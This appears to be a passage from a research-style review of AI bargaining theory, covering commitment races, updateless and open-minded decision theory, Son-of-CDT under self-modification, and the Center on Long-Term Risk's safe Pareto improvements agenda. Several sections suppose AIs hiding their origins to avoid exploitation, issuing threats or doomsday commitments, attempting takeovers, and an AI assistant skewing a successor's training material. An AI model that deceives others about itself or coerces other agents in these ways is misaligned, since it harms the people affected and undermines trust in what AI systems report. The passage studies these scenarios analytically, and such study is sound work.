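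Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar argument about deals over the world after AGI. Some of these deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out, so the parties have to make them before they have had time to reflect seriously.

Even so, developers may fail to agree. Torges considers two solutions: separate AIs with compatible features, or a single AI built jointly. He models the choice as a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends would rather go to either concert together than go alone, but each prefers a different one. If one friend chooses first, the other follows. If they choose at the same time, they may end up at different concerts. Suppose a shared evening is worth 3 to the friend who prefers that concert and 2 to the other, and an evening alone is worth nothing. In the only equilibrium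 in which both behave alike, each picks their own favourite with 60% probability, and they go to different concerts 52% of the time. If they play repeatedly, each may put up with some evenings alone in the hope that the other will give in.

A close race between developers resembles the simultaneous game, because each settles on its design before seeing the other's, while successive releases resemble the repeated game. In Torges's model, agreement is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, but that developer may be so far ahead that its AI has no serious rival to bargain with. A developer in a close race could try to force agreement by committing to its preferred design first, but its rival could do the same at the same time.

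Torges's case also requires developers to know which features would prevent conflict without knowing who would gain from them. A company that expects to stay ahead can probably guess that it would do well under a rule that rewards strength, and research into how the rules work may make such guesses easier. Still, the argument gives developers a good reason to seek an agreement soon, before the guesses improve. It gives a single developer much less reason to choose a standard of fairness on its own, since its AI could then clash with a rival's AI that uses a different standard.

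### Committing without locking oneself in

Agents might escape the race by making more flexible commitments, such as a promise to bargain again after a clash. Clifton describes a hierarchy of such fallbacks, each used if the one before it fails. This would save the successors in the 60% example if both had compatible fallbacks.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni grants that conditional commitments seem to prevent simple oversights, such as failing to plan for a counterpart that has also committed. But he argues that agents still have an incentive to limit how far their decisions depend on each other's. If Alice's policy is to demand 60% unless Bob insists on more than 40%, Bob will insist. To protect herself, she must make her policy independent of some of what he does, and he has the same incentive.

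*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) includes a version of this argument. Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, she may stop listening for Bob's commitments so that he gains nothing by rushing to make one. Bob may do the same, and then neither learns of the other's demand until it is too late. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to people treating the matter as settled.

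An agent could also refuse unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose it thinks 30 of the 60 hours is a fair share for its counterpart, which demands 40. If the agent accepts with a probability slightly below three quarters, the counterpart can expect slightly less than 30 hours and would have done better to ask for 30. This protects the agent without a race to commit first and without making conflict certain. But a counterpart that sincerely believes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is fair may keep demanding 40, and then the talks fail more than a quarter of the time. The policy also can't deter a counterpart that committed to its demand before learning about the policy.

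### Does updateless reasoning end the race?

Another proposed solution is updatelessness, a feature of some logical decision theories. An updateless agent follows whichever plan looked best from its initial beliefs, even if it later learns that departing from the plan would be better for it. In Chicken, it might plan to keep driving straight whatever the other driver does. If the other driver predicts this, they will swerve. The updateless agent can also study its opponent safely, because what it learns won't make it yield unless its plan already called for yielding. It therefore seems to have no reason to avoid thinking.

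Choosing the plan is difficult because it has to settle which facts about Bob will change Alice's behaviour. If too many do, he can manipulate her, and if too few do, she may crash into a driver who was never going to swerve. The right balance depends on what she believed about other drivers at the start. Two updateless agents that begin by expecting others to be timid may both plan never to yield, and so crash. Updatelessness also does not remove the pressure to hurry. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a bundle of commitments at once, and an agent still has to decide how long to think about game theory beforehand.

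Early plans may also leave out possibilities the agent hasn't thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), using a game of Chicken between Alice and an opponent that moves first but can predict her perfectly. A normal opponent drives straight only if it predicts that Alice will then swerve, while a "crazy" one always drives straight. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves while the opponent drives straight, and nothing if only the opponent swerves.

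If Alice plans to always drive straight, she loses 10*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the opponent is crazy. If she plans to swerve whenever the opponent drives straight, she always loses 1, because a normal opponent will predict this and drive straight, as a crazy one would. Planning to swerve is therefore better if *p* is above one tenth.

Suppose Alice has never considered that her opponent might be crazy, so she plans always to drive straight. Then she sees her opponent driving straight and realises that it might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice keeps to her plan and crashes if the opponent is crazy. An open-minded Alice asks what she should have believed at the outset, had she thought of this possibility, and follows the plan she should have chosen then. If she decides that *p* should have been 20%, she swerves, and expects to lose 1 instead of 2.

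But Alice's open-mindedness can also hurt her. A normal opponent that foresees her change of mind will drive straight to bring it about, and she will lose 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both immune to this trick and optimal by the agent's revised view of what it should have believed. They would accept some exploitation to avoid being stuck with a badly informed plan.

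Their result gives designers a definite goal, since occasional exploitation does far less harm than a catastrophic crash. But Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded if, for instance, other agents found a fixed plan easier to simulate and therefore more convincing. That would bring back the incentive to commit early.

### Could a superintelligence simply avoid the race?

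The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* makes the sceptic's case. It considers artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe that learn about each other only by running simulations, and argues that they are under no real time pressure. Each can refuse to simulate the other, think for as long as it likes about what to demand, and look only after it has committed, so its main deadline is the moment it looks. If each demands slightly less than half, there is no conflict.

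The post also proposes graduated penalties for demands that overlap. If each side insists on 51% of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small overlap causes only a small loss. But if both insisted on 60%, as in the earlier illustration, each would end up with 20%, and 60% of the pie would be gone.

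Within four days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Alice could add an exception to her policy and give way to any agent that made itself immovable before it knew about the exception. She seems to lose nothing by this, since the exception can't have encouraged anyone it applies to. But if many agents reason this way, an agent that makes itself immovable without knowing about such exceptions will win again, and the race may return. The author still thought the penalties might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

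Even if the original argument had held, it would have applied to agents that can put off learning anything about each other until they are ready. Rival AIs on Earth couldn't easily do that, because they would be competing for the same customers, chips or territory while still developing. A mature superintelligence might know how to stay out of a commitment race and still be bound by what a cruder predecessor did.

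Whether an earlier commitment would hold depends on its form. A far more capable successor may find a loophole in a rule that it merely has to obey, or remove the rule. It may see no reason to do either if the commitment is part of how it judges its options.

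## The case that an agent's starting decision theory survives self-modification

An AI that can rewrite itself chooses its rewrites using the decision theory it already has. A CDT agent installs a new rule if doing so would cause better results, while an EDT agent installs it if learning that it had done so would be good news. If these tests favour different rules, two agents that start with different theories may keep differing however capable they become. Developers could then influence a superintelligence through the decision theory it starts with, even if it is free to change anything about itself.

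Let *F*(*D*) be the theory that an agent following *D* would install if it could install any theory. A theory is reflectively stable if *F*(*D*) = *D*, meaning that an agent following it would keep it after examining it. Yudkowsky claims that there are several such theories. In his view, *F*(CDT) is Son-of-CDT, *F*(Son-of-CDT) is also Son-of-CDT, and *F*(LDT) is LDT, so an agent that starts with CDT changes once and never arrives at LDT. He compares this to goals. An agent doesn't acquire better goals just by getting better at pursuing the ones it has, and it may not acquire a better decision theory that way either.

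### Newcomb's problem for an agent that can rewrite itself

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. In the version described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

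A CDT agent treats the contents of the opaque box as settled. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the box is full, it values the opaque box at $10,000 and both boxes at $11,000. Both boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever the chance, so it takes both. An EDT agent that believes the predictor is right 99% of the time expects $990,000 if it takes one box and $11,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

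Now suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that it will play on Friday, and it can rewrite itself on Monday night. If the predictor will examine it on Wednesday, the agent should bind itself to take one box, because this will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the opaque box. The new rule must also stop the agent from changing back. Otherwise, by Thursday, with the prediction over, the agent would return to CDT and decide to take both boxes. The predictor would foresee this on Wednesday and leave the opaque box empty.

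If the predictor examined the agent on Sunday, nothing the agent does on Monday night can affect what is in the box. The predictor may have foreseen the rewrite itself, but the agent regards that prediction as settled too. A rule of taking one box would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing, so it installs a rule of taking both.

The resulting agent is Son-of-CDT. It takes one box if the prediction depends on an examination made after the rewrite, and both boxes if the examination came earlier. With a perfect predictor, the winnings are as follows.

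| | Predictor examined the agent before the rewrite | Predictor examined the agent after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT agent that can't rewrite itself** | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Son-of-CDT** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **LDT agent** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The LDT agent has no reason to rewrite its decision theory, because its choices don't depend on when the predictor modeled its reasoning.

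Son-of-CDT treats copies of itself in the same way. If a CDT agent rewrites itself and a company then copies it, the rewrite determines the copies' rule, so the agent has reason to make them cooperate with one another. If the company makes two copies first and each then rewrites itself in a separate data centre, neither rewrite has a causal effect on the other copy. Each copy therefore installs a rule that defects against the other, and in the earlier prisoner's dilemma both get 0 instead of 1. Two LDT agents in the same position would cooperate.

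An EDT agent also has reason to rewrite itself. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* points out that an EDT agent won't pay once it is safe, because paying is no longer evidence that it will survive. Before the rescue, it would therefore want to bind itself to pay. But if it rewrote itself on Monday, it would still choose to take one box from a predictor that had examined it on Sunday, because installing that rule is evidence that the predictor expected it to take one box. So CDT and EDT agents both improve on their starting theories but end up with different ones.

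### Can an LDT agent take $9.99 out of $10?

Yudkowsky applied this to bargaining in the 2018 discussion with Cohen, using an ultimatum game in which a CDT agent proposes how to split $10 with an LDT agent. Yudkowsky claims that the LDT agent can predictably refuse any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent treats that refusal as fixed, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent, since it would get nothing if it offered less.

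Cohen asked why the CDT agent couldn't solve this in advance by replacing itself, before any other AGI exists, with something that nobody can exploit. Yudkowsky replied that the CDT agent would consider building a successor that insists on an even split, but would predict that LDT agents will refuse $5 from that successor too. The stubborn successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent, so the CDT agent builds the compliant one. An LDT agent can follow this reasoning and see that refusing is profitable. The CDT agent never considers that the LDT agent refuses because it has foreseen this surrender, since the CDT agent's choice doesn't physically cause the refusal, and so each successor inherits the same weakness.

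This is the Sunday case of Newcomb's problem with the LDT agent as the predictor. The same holds if someone builds the LDT agent years later, as long as it can still reconstruct how the CDT agent decided what to build.

Cohen doubted that an LDT agent could say which agents to treat this way. The rule can't cover every agent created after a CDT agent existed, because some human has presumably already followed CDT, and every later agent would qualify. Ancestry also seems to be the wrong test. If people built an LDT agent, and one of them had an ancestor who followed CDT, that test would have later LDT agents offer it only a cent. A CDT agent could also create many different agents that share its goals. If LDT agents treated any of them fairly, it would create that one.

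Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that all CDT agents should tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT. Cohen still thought Son-of-CDT "could be literally anything", because what a CDT agent builds depends on which adversaries it expects to meet.

Yudkowsky's answer does deal with the puzzle about ancestors. The LDT agent considers whether a known policy of refusal would have affected the decision to build its counterpart. If so, refusing can benefit the LDT agent, whoever the counterpart's ancestors were. But the LDT agent would need a great deal of information to reconstruct its counterpart's origins. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* treats it as speculative that even advanced AIs could base their commitments on the decision theory that produced a counterpart's commitment, as well as on the commitment itself.

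The test also has to be fairly reliable, because an LDT agent that wrongly refuses $5 gets nothing. Suppose a share *y* of the agents that an LDT agent meets come from makers that foresaw its refusal and gave in, while the rest will never offer more than $5. Refusing anything below $9.99 earns $9.99 from each agent in the first group and nothing from the others, or $9.99*y* on average. Accepting $5 or more earns at least $5 from every agent. Refusing is therefore better only if *y* is above about one half. Stubborn agents might be common, since a CDT agent could have bound itself to even splits before it had thought about LDT agents or their refusal. It would then have won by committing in ignorance, as agents do in a commitment race.

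Linda Linsefors raised a different objection in the same discussion. Yudkowsky had assumed that the LDT agent knows its counterpart's history. Son-of-CDT might hide that history, pretend it had always followed something like LDT, or leave the LDT agent unsure. Son-of-CDT would then be safe from exploitation if it made the right changes to itself.

Hiding its past would probably work for Son-of-CDT against an LDT agent that has to make a single offer to a stranger. Hiding is harder for an AI that also wants others to trust its commitments, because an inspection that shows which commitments are in force may also show where they came from. Developers also publish much about how they build their systems, and rivals can study earlier releases. Son-of-CDT could keep its past private and lose some credibility, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how many LDT agents it expects to meet.

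These objections do not refute the basic claim about self-modification. A CDT agent that rewrites itself protects itself against predictions the rewrite can still influence, and has no reason by its own standards to do more. The $9.99 figure is much less secure, because it requires an LDT agent that can reliably identify such agents and a CDT agent that foresees the refusal before making its own commitment.

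Yudkowsky accepted that developers might get away with a CDT agent as their first AGI if it thought only about a limited range of things close to it in space, time and probability, lacked general superintelligence, and could not modify itself freely. He argued that they should still understand LDT first, so they would know which thoughts to keep the CDT agent from having. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, went further and called the study of decision theory necessary for aligning systems smarter than people. Rob Bensinger later gave a different reason for such work. The strange recommendations of both CDT and EDT suggested to him that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work. He wrote that the work had never mainly been about the risk that someone might build CDT into an AI.

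### Is a decision theory more like a value or a belief?

Tyre's question about the seed AI led to a dispute over how far intelligent agents will converge. One participant argued that a decision theory is more like a set of values than a set of factual beliefs. Intelligent agents with different values have no general reason to end up with the same ones, and CDT and EDT agents likewise turn themselves into agents that differ from each other.

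Another participant found this extremely unlikely, arguing that greater intelligence would surely make an agent more willing to cooperate with its own copies. The first participant agreed that CDT agents would rewrite themselves to do so, but said that the resulting Son-of-CDT would still behave differently from what an EDT agent becomes. A third noted that a CDT agent would arrange to cooperate only with copies whose actions its commitment could causally affect, which rules out any copy too far away for a signal ever to reach.

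The second participant then compared decision theories to priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence. For example, one agent might think a die is 10% likely to be loaded, and another 90%. If both then see twenty rolls that are each twice as likely with a loaded die, even the doubter will put the odds that it's loaded above 100,000 to 1. But an agent that started at exactly zero will stay there, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Evidence therefore makes agents converge only if their priors belong to the same class, and the same might be true of decision theories. The participant guessed that all actual minds may belong to a single class, but wasn't confident and said the question hadn't been studied.

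Doubters change their minds about the die because the rolls surprise them. A CDT agent would need a similar surprise to correct itself. Watching others take one box and leave with $1,000,000 doesn't surprise it, because it expected the predictor to favour them. It thinks that they faced a full box, that it faced an empty one, and that each of them could have had another $1,000. CDT and EDT agents can agree about everything that has happened and will happen, and still disagree about what to do. No observation settles that disagreement, so in this respect a decision theory is more like a value than a belief.

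Values and decision theories can still change through argument. People have changed their minds about Newcomb's problem, and an AI might too. But so far, argument doesn't seem to bring everyone to the same view. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports no consensus after decades of lively debate. A superintelligence could find an argument that everyone has missed, but sceptics who rely on this are predicting the outcome of an unresolved philosophical dispute.

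Evaluations of current language models' views on decision theory don't settle the question either. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which more capable models were more favourable to EDT, but the Kimi experiment showed that training can push a model towards CDT.

The fixed-point argument also assumes that the AI starts with a decision theory. An AI built on a language model may have no settled theory, only a mixture of habits and arguments from its training. One commenter on DiGiovanni's 2023 post suggested that an agent that eventually adopts a theory probably won't have had a clear position before. Its first clear position might then be something like LDT, in which case it would never have been a CDT agent that turned into Son-of-CDT.

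Such an AI would choose its theory by doing philosophy, so its makers would influence the choice by affecting how well it does philosophy. Wei Dai has argued that an early AI should ideally solve decision theory for itself. He worries most that bad philosophy would lead to mistakes subtler than choosing CDT or Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky was sceptical in 2012 of asking an AI to answer a philosophical question that its makers couldn't. In his view, philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the right answer, and more computing power doesn't provide one. He asked readers to imagine someone who claimed to have written a program that would solve free will in a thousand years of computing time.

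There may also be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. DiGiovanni has asked whether people would then have more reason to work on such questions themselves, since they couldn't simply delegate them to AIs. If there is nothing for a wiser AI to discover, its conclusions will depend on the starting points and methods it was given.

### Attitudes that don't correct themselves

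In the agenda, DiGiovanni goes beyond the claim about CDT and says, citing Cooper and colleagues, that AIs' attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting". DiGiovanni then asks how far the attitudes of early AIs and of people might shape later AIs' willingness to use safe Pareto improvements, even if nobody locks those attitudes in.

The agenda assumes without argument that becoming more capable doesn't reliably correct an agent's bad attitudes the way it would correct bad arithmetic. The fixed-point argument supports a version of this claim, because an agent that judges replacements by its present theory has no independent standard for finding that theory wrong. The claim still allows that developers may train a bad attitude away, though whether trained dispositions last is a separate question.

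An agent's starting decision theory could influence later systems without being locked in. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to help write the training material for its next model, and the assistant regards cooperation between copies of an agent as an error in reasoning. It may leave out examples of such cooperation or present them as mistakes. The next model can still reject that view, but it will have seen fewer arguments for cooperating, and it will help train the model after it. The final system's view then depends partly on the first assistant's.

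The company's commercial interests may also favour a particular final decision theory. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one commenter thought that companies would want AIs that behave like Son-of-CDT, since such AIs coordinate well wherever coordination is beneficial, and that companies would have no incentive to make them think sensibly about decision theory beyond that. Another replied that training AIs to cooperate with their copies would probably push them towards EDT or LDT, because those are the main pro-cooperation views the models already know.

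The second commenter seems to describe the training of language models better, since they learn from text about existing theories and little of that text covers Son-of-CDT. The first may still be right about what companies will pay for. A developer who follows CDT is in much the same position as the CDT agent on Monday night. It would want its AI to take one box if predictors will examine the AI later, but would gain nothing from making it behave like an LDT agent in cases where the predictions can no longer change.

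### Commitments that fall short of LDT

In 2023, a critic suggested to DiGiovanni that the difference between CDT and LDT agents might disappear if CDT agents commit themselves to act as LDT agents would. The critic argued that agents that fail to make such commitments will lose resources, so competition should favour LDT or something that behaves just like it.

They discussed counterfactual mugging, in which a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the stranger pays the agent $10,000, but only if the stranger predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. The critic said a CDT agent would commit to paying, or to a broad policy that covers all such cases.

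DiGiovanni agreed that the agent would commit if it had the chance and the commitment could affect the prediction. But the agent may find itself facing the stranger after the coin has landed tails, with no earlier chance to commit. An LDT agent that pays is then $100 poorer, and if such cases were common, competition would work against it. DiGiovanni thinks competition favours agents that others treat better after observing them, but not agents that do what would have helped if others had been able to observe them.

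The same distinction applies to an agent choosing what to demand. If Alice can show Bob that she has bound herself to a fair demand before he makes his own, she may gain from doing so under any decision theory. If Bob will choose without seeing her commitment, her restraint can't cause his. She needs some other reason to think their demands are correlated. DiGiovanni doubts that two AIs with different origins would reason similarly enough for one's greed to imply the other's.

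Competition may therefore do little to make CDT agents adopt LDT. It may do equally little to remove LDT from an agent that already has it, because the two theories lead to the same behavior wherever commitments are visible in time, and problems like counterfactual mugging, where an LDT agent pays a stranger after losing a coin toss, rarely come up. A starting theory might survive because it seldom makes enough difference for anyone to remove it.

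### How much bargaining turns on decision theory

Many cases that seem to test decision theory do not. In a program game, each program reads the other and responds to what it reads, so the influence between them is ordinary causation. DiGiovanni points out that CDT agents can therefore use such programs, including the more robust ones, so AIs that can read each other's commitments don't need LDT to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

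Nate Soares has argued that situations like Newcomb's problem are everywhere, because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions, and others act on it. For example, an interviewer might see in a candidate's face that the candidate is considering something dishonest. DiGiovanni replied that candidates can shape their demeanour beforehand, which is again cause and effect. A critic answered that trying to look trustworthy is never quite the same as being trustworthy. This is true, but the difference matters only if it is large enough to change what the candidate should do.

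The race to commit from the previous section shows how large it might have to be. In that race, committing alone brings 60, mutual restraint 50 and a clash nothing. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 18% chance that Bob reasons exactly as she does and will make the same choice, and is sure that he will otherwise hold back. If she follows LDT, she values committing at 0.82 × 60 = 49.2 and holding back at 50, so she holds back. If she follows CDT, she treats Bob's choice as settled and thinks the chance that he has committed is at most 18%. Committing is the better choice whenever that chance is below one fifth, so she commits.

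If Alice puts the chance that Bob reasons as she does at only 10%, committing is worth 54 to her under LDT, and she commits under either theory. With these payoffs, an LDT agent declines to commit only if that chance is above one in six. It might easily be that high for two AIs that come from the same model, but it might not be for two from rival companies. In that case, if neither can see the other's commitment in time, a shared belief in LDT won't stop them from clashing.

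Decision theory probably matters most when others predict an agent's behavior and set their policies before it can commit. A rival company might study today's models to predict how their successors will respond to threats, and fix its own AI's policy accordingly. If the rival's AI has irreversibly committed to that policy, Son-of-CDT will respond to its threats just as a CDT agent would, while an LDT agent may refuse to give in. Whether the refusal prevents the threat depends on how accurate the prediction was. If the rival wrongly expected the LDT agent to give in, it may carry out the threat.

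Even where decision theory matters, it leaves much of a bargaining policy undetermined. An LDT agent still needs beliefs about how its counterparts reason and a view of what counts as an unfair demand. A developer who gave an AI a lasting attachment to LDT would still have to decide, or let the AI decide, whether a counterpart that can use all 60 hours of computing time is entitled to 30 hours or 40.

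## The case for keeping options open and preparing to delegate

Developers could help future agents avoid destructive conflict without deciding how those agents should bargain. They would only have to avoid choices that rule out good bargaining methods later, and could leave the details to more capable AIs. This aim is more modest than giving an AI a lasting decision theory, and it is compatible with much of what sceptics say about superintelligence.

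The Center on Long-Term Risk has built a research programme around one family of methods, safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). DiGiovanni, who leads the programme, published its agenda in April 2026. An SPI replaces the bargaining programs that agents would otherwise have followed with new ones, under which no agent does worse than under the originals. This must hold for every combination of original programs under consideration, so agents can agree to an SPI before they know how they would have bargained without it.

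In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) seminar, the computer scientist Nathaniel Sauerberg explained why this is useful. Whether a deal benefits both sides depends on what would have happened without it. The two sides may not know this or may disagree about it, and posturing may stop them from revealing what they believe. Sauerberg looks for commitments that improve the payoffs without changing the strategic structure of the dispute.

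### Why cheaper conflict can mean more conflict

Simply making conflict less destructive could backfire. In the race to commit described earlier, where a clash leaves both agents with nothing, an agent gains by committing only if it puts the chance that the other has already committed below one in five.

Suppose the agents find a way to limit the damage from a clash, so that each gets 30 instead of nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other agent has committed, committing is now worth 60(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, while holding back is still worth 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q*. Committing is then the better choice whenever *q* is below one half. Some agents that would have held back will now commit, so there will be more clashes.

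In an SPI, the agents make conflict less harmful but commit to bargain as if they hadn't. Here, each would still commit only when *q* was below one fifth. They would clash as often as before, but each clash would leave them with 30.

DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually robust partly because they don't change what agents demand. Training an AI to demand more could cause conflict, and training it to demand less could let others exploit it. SPIs also don't require agents to agree on what is fair. Two agents that never agree on whether to use the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can still agree that their dispute shouldn't destroy what they are bargaining over.

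### How a surrogate goal redirects threats

One kind of SPI gives an agent's successor a surrogate goal, an added goal that threats can target instead of the agent's original goals. The added goal can be meaningless. For example, Alice might build a successor that hates the idea of anyone making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across.

Suppose Bob is thinking of threatening to destroy Alice's data centre, which she values at 100, unless her successor hands over 20. He would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, and there is a 70% chance that the successor gives in. He could instead threaten to make the sphere, and he would lose 4 by making it. The successor hates the sphere about as much as it would hate losing the data centre, so it is just as likely to give in.

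| | Threat to destroy the data centre | Threat to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's demand** | 20 | 20 |
| **Chance that the successor gives in** | 70% | 70% |
| **Bob's expected gain** | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| **Alice's expected loss, by her original goals** | 44 | 14 |

Bob prefers to threaten to make the sphere because he would lose slightly less by carrying out that threat. DiGiovanni allows that this could lead Bob to demand very slightly more, but Bob has almost no reason to change his demand, since the successor resists each possible demand as firmly as before. Alice's successor still hands over 20 most of the time, so the surrogate goal doesn't make her any better at resisting threats. But if the successor refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a useless sphere instead of destroying a data centre.

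An agent can get the same effect without changing its values by adopting a policy that DiGiovanni calls concession-equivalent. Under this policy, the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener *α* times as much to carry out. In the example, *α* is 5/4. It must be above 1 for Bob to prefer the surrogate threat, and Alice can choose a higher value if he doubts that her successor cares about the sphere.

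The successor must respond to a threat to make the sphere much as it would to a threat to bomb the data centre. If it is less worried about the sphere, Bob may go back to threatening the data centre, and if it is more worried, he can demand more. It must also judge whether the person threatening to make a sphere would otherwise have threatened the data centre. Someone who would never bomb a data centre might be willing to make a sphere, so an agent that gives in to every surrogate threat could attract threats it would not otherwise face. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can learn to treat the two kinds of threat alike.

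### Renegotiating before the doomsday device goes off

Agents can also agree to bargain again if their first attempt fails. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, are negotiating over the values of a successor, and each submits a program to a central server. Alice's program demands 50% whatever happens. Bob's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if she refuses. Since the demands add up to 130%, Bob's device goes off.

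Both agents could instead submit a renegotiation program. Such a program does exactly what the original would have done unless the other side's program also renegotiates. In that case, it makes the original demand and, if the talks fail, proposes a less destructive outcome, which takes effect only if the other program proposes the same one. Here, both programs could propose that each side attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices. Alice still demands 50% and Bob 80%, so the talks still fail, and the two may then fight for control, but without using the devices.

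Bob couldn't have got more from Alice by refusing to renegotiate, because her program demands 50% whether or not his renegotiates. If he agrees, he can still use the doomsday threat against any program that doesn't renegotiate.

The agents could choose a milder fallback, such as accepting the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni mentions two historical precedents, single combat and counting coup, a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. DiGiovanni adds that there are important differences, one of which is probably that an army whose champion lost could go on fighting, whereas AIs might be able to bind themselves to accept the result.

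### Why protect an option that AIs will probably use?

If SPIs are so useful, a superintelligence will presumably discover and use them. DiGiovanni agrees that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without help, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. The AIs or their overseers might close off the option by mistake, and general progress in AI might not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

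Suppose there is a 90% chance that AIs would use an SPI in a dispute where it would prevent catastrophe. Research that cut the remaining 10% risk by a tenth would raise this to 91%. That increase could justify the work of a few researchers if the conflict would be bad enough, but only if the SPI would have prevented it.

The sceptic's point about superintelligence makes Δ smaller in the product *r* × *s* × Δ, since things will probably go well anyway. But *s* may be larger than for other work on bargaining, because an option that a developer keeps open only has to last until an AI can use it, whereas a disposition has to survive every later round of training.

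In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, published in November, DiGiovanni (2026) aims for the powerful AIs that the Center can influence to use SPIs, and for the agents they bargain with to be willing to take part. He expects those AIs to be better able than people to implement SPIs, partly because they will be better at making commitments. People still have a role because early decisions could prevent AIs from using SPIs or remove the AIs' reasons to agree to them. He thinks both risks are greater if the leading AI companies pay little attention to SPIs.

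### Why an agent might refuse to take part

By definition, an SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if everyone uses it, but an individual agent might still expect to do better by refusing. Alice may fear that Bob will demand more once he knows she will accept a fallback. She may also fear that agents that don't use SPIs will see her willingness as a weakness and bargain harder against her. An agent might also opt out to look aggressive, an obstacle that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* overview mentions.

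Agents that all want an SPI can also disagree about which one to use. Alice might propose settling the doomsday dispute by lottery, while Bob proposes a simulated war that he expects to win. If each insists on their own proposal, they face the same kind of dispute that SPIs were meant to resolve. Researchers call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) find in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that each agent in a program game always prefers to use renegotiation, under what they call mild conditions on the agents' beliefs. Under similar conditions, each agent is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome (one that wastes nothing).

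If two agents are dividing 100 units that both want, the worst efficient outcome for either is to get nothing while the other gets everything. The result therefore guarantees each agent at least what it would get by conceding completely. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a shorter account of the work, calls this minimum each player's least preferred trade outcome. Even this guarantee is useful, because conceding everything is much better than a doomsday device going off.

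The low guarantee also makes the offer safe. If Alice accepts only fallbacks that give Bob no more than he would have got by conceding everything, he can't gain by wrecking the talks to reach the fallback. She can offer a set of such fallbacks, and if he does the same, they can find one that is in both sets without first agreeing on a favourite.

In the agenda, DiGiovanni is more cautious about the conditions. The proof assumes that agents choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by announcing a commitment first. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but he wants to check this more precisely.

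The proof also assumes that an agent doesn't expect others to punish it for using SPIs. If Alice offers a fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against SPI users, Bob has a reason not to punish her, because he would lose the fallback. But Bob might be afraid to study Alice closely, in case what he learns lets her exploit him. He might look only at whether she uses SPIs and demand more from everyone who does.

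Agents must also be able to check what each other's programs would have done in different circumstances. Alice has to know that Bob would have demanded 80% even if she had refused to renegotiate. She could read this from a short program, but not reliably from the weights of a current language model. DiGiovanni asks whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. If Bob gave an AI a surrogate goal and left all his bargaining to it, others might only have to verify that its goals had changed.

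One of the published algorithms also has a flaw. It offers a fallback to any agent willing to use a certain kind of renegotiation, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with pointing this out, and thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix it.

These open questions weaken the prediction that AIs will use SPIs by default, because it is not yet clear when an agent would have good reason to. They also make it less certain that developers would do any good by protecting SPIs, since few agents may ever choose them if the conditions that favor them turn out to be rare.

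### Surrogate goals may have to come first

Agents might change their demands merely because they expect an SPI to limit the damage from a clash. Suppose Alice is racing Bob to commit to a demand, hers would be for 60, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that he has already committed. If a clash would leave both with nothing, committing is worth 42 to her and holding back is worth 47, so she holds back. If she expects a fallback that gives each of them 30 after a clash, committing is worth 51, so she commits.

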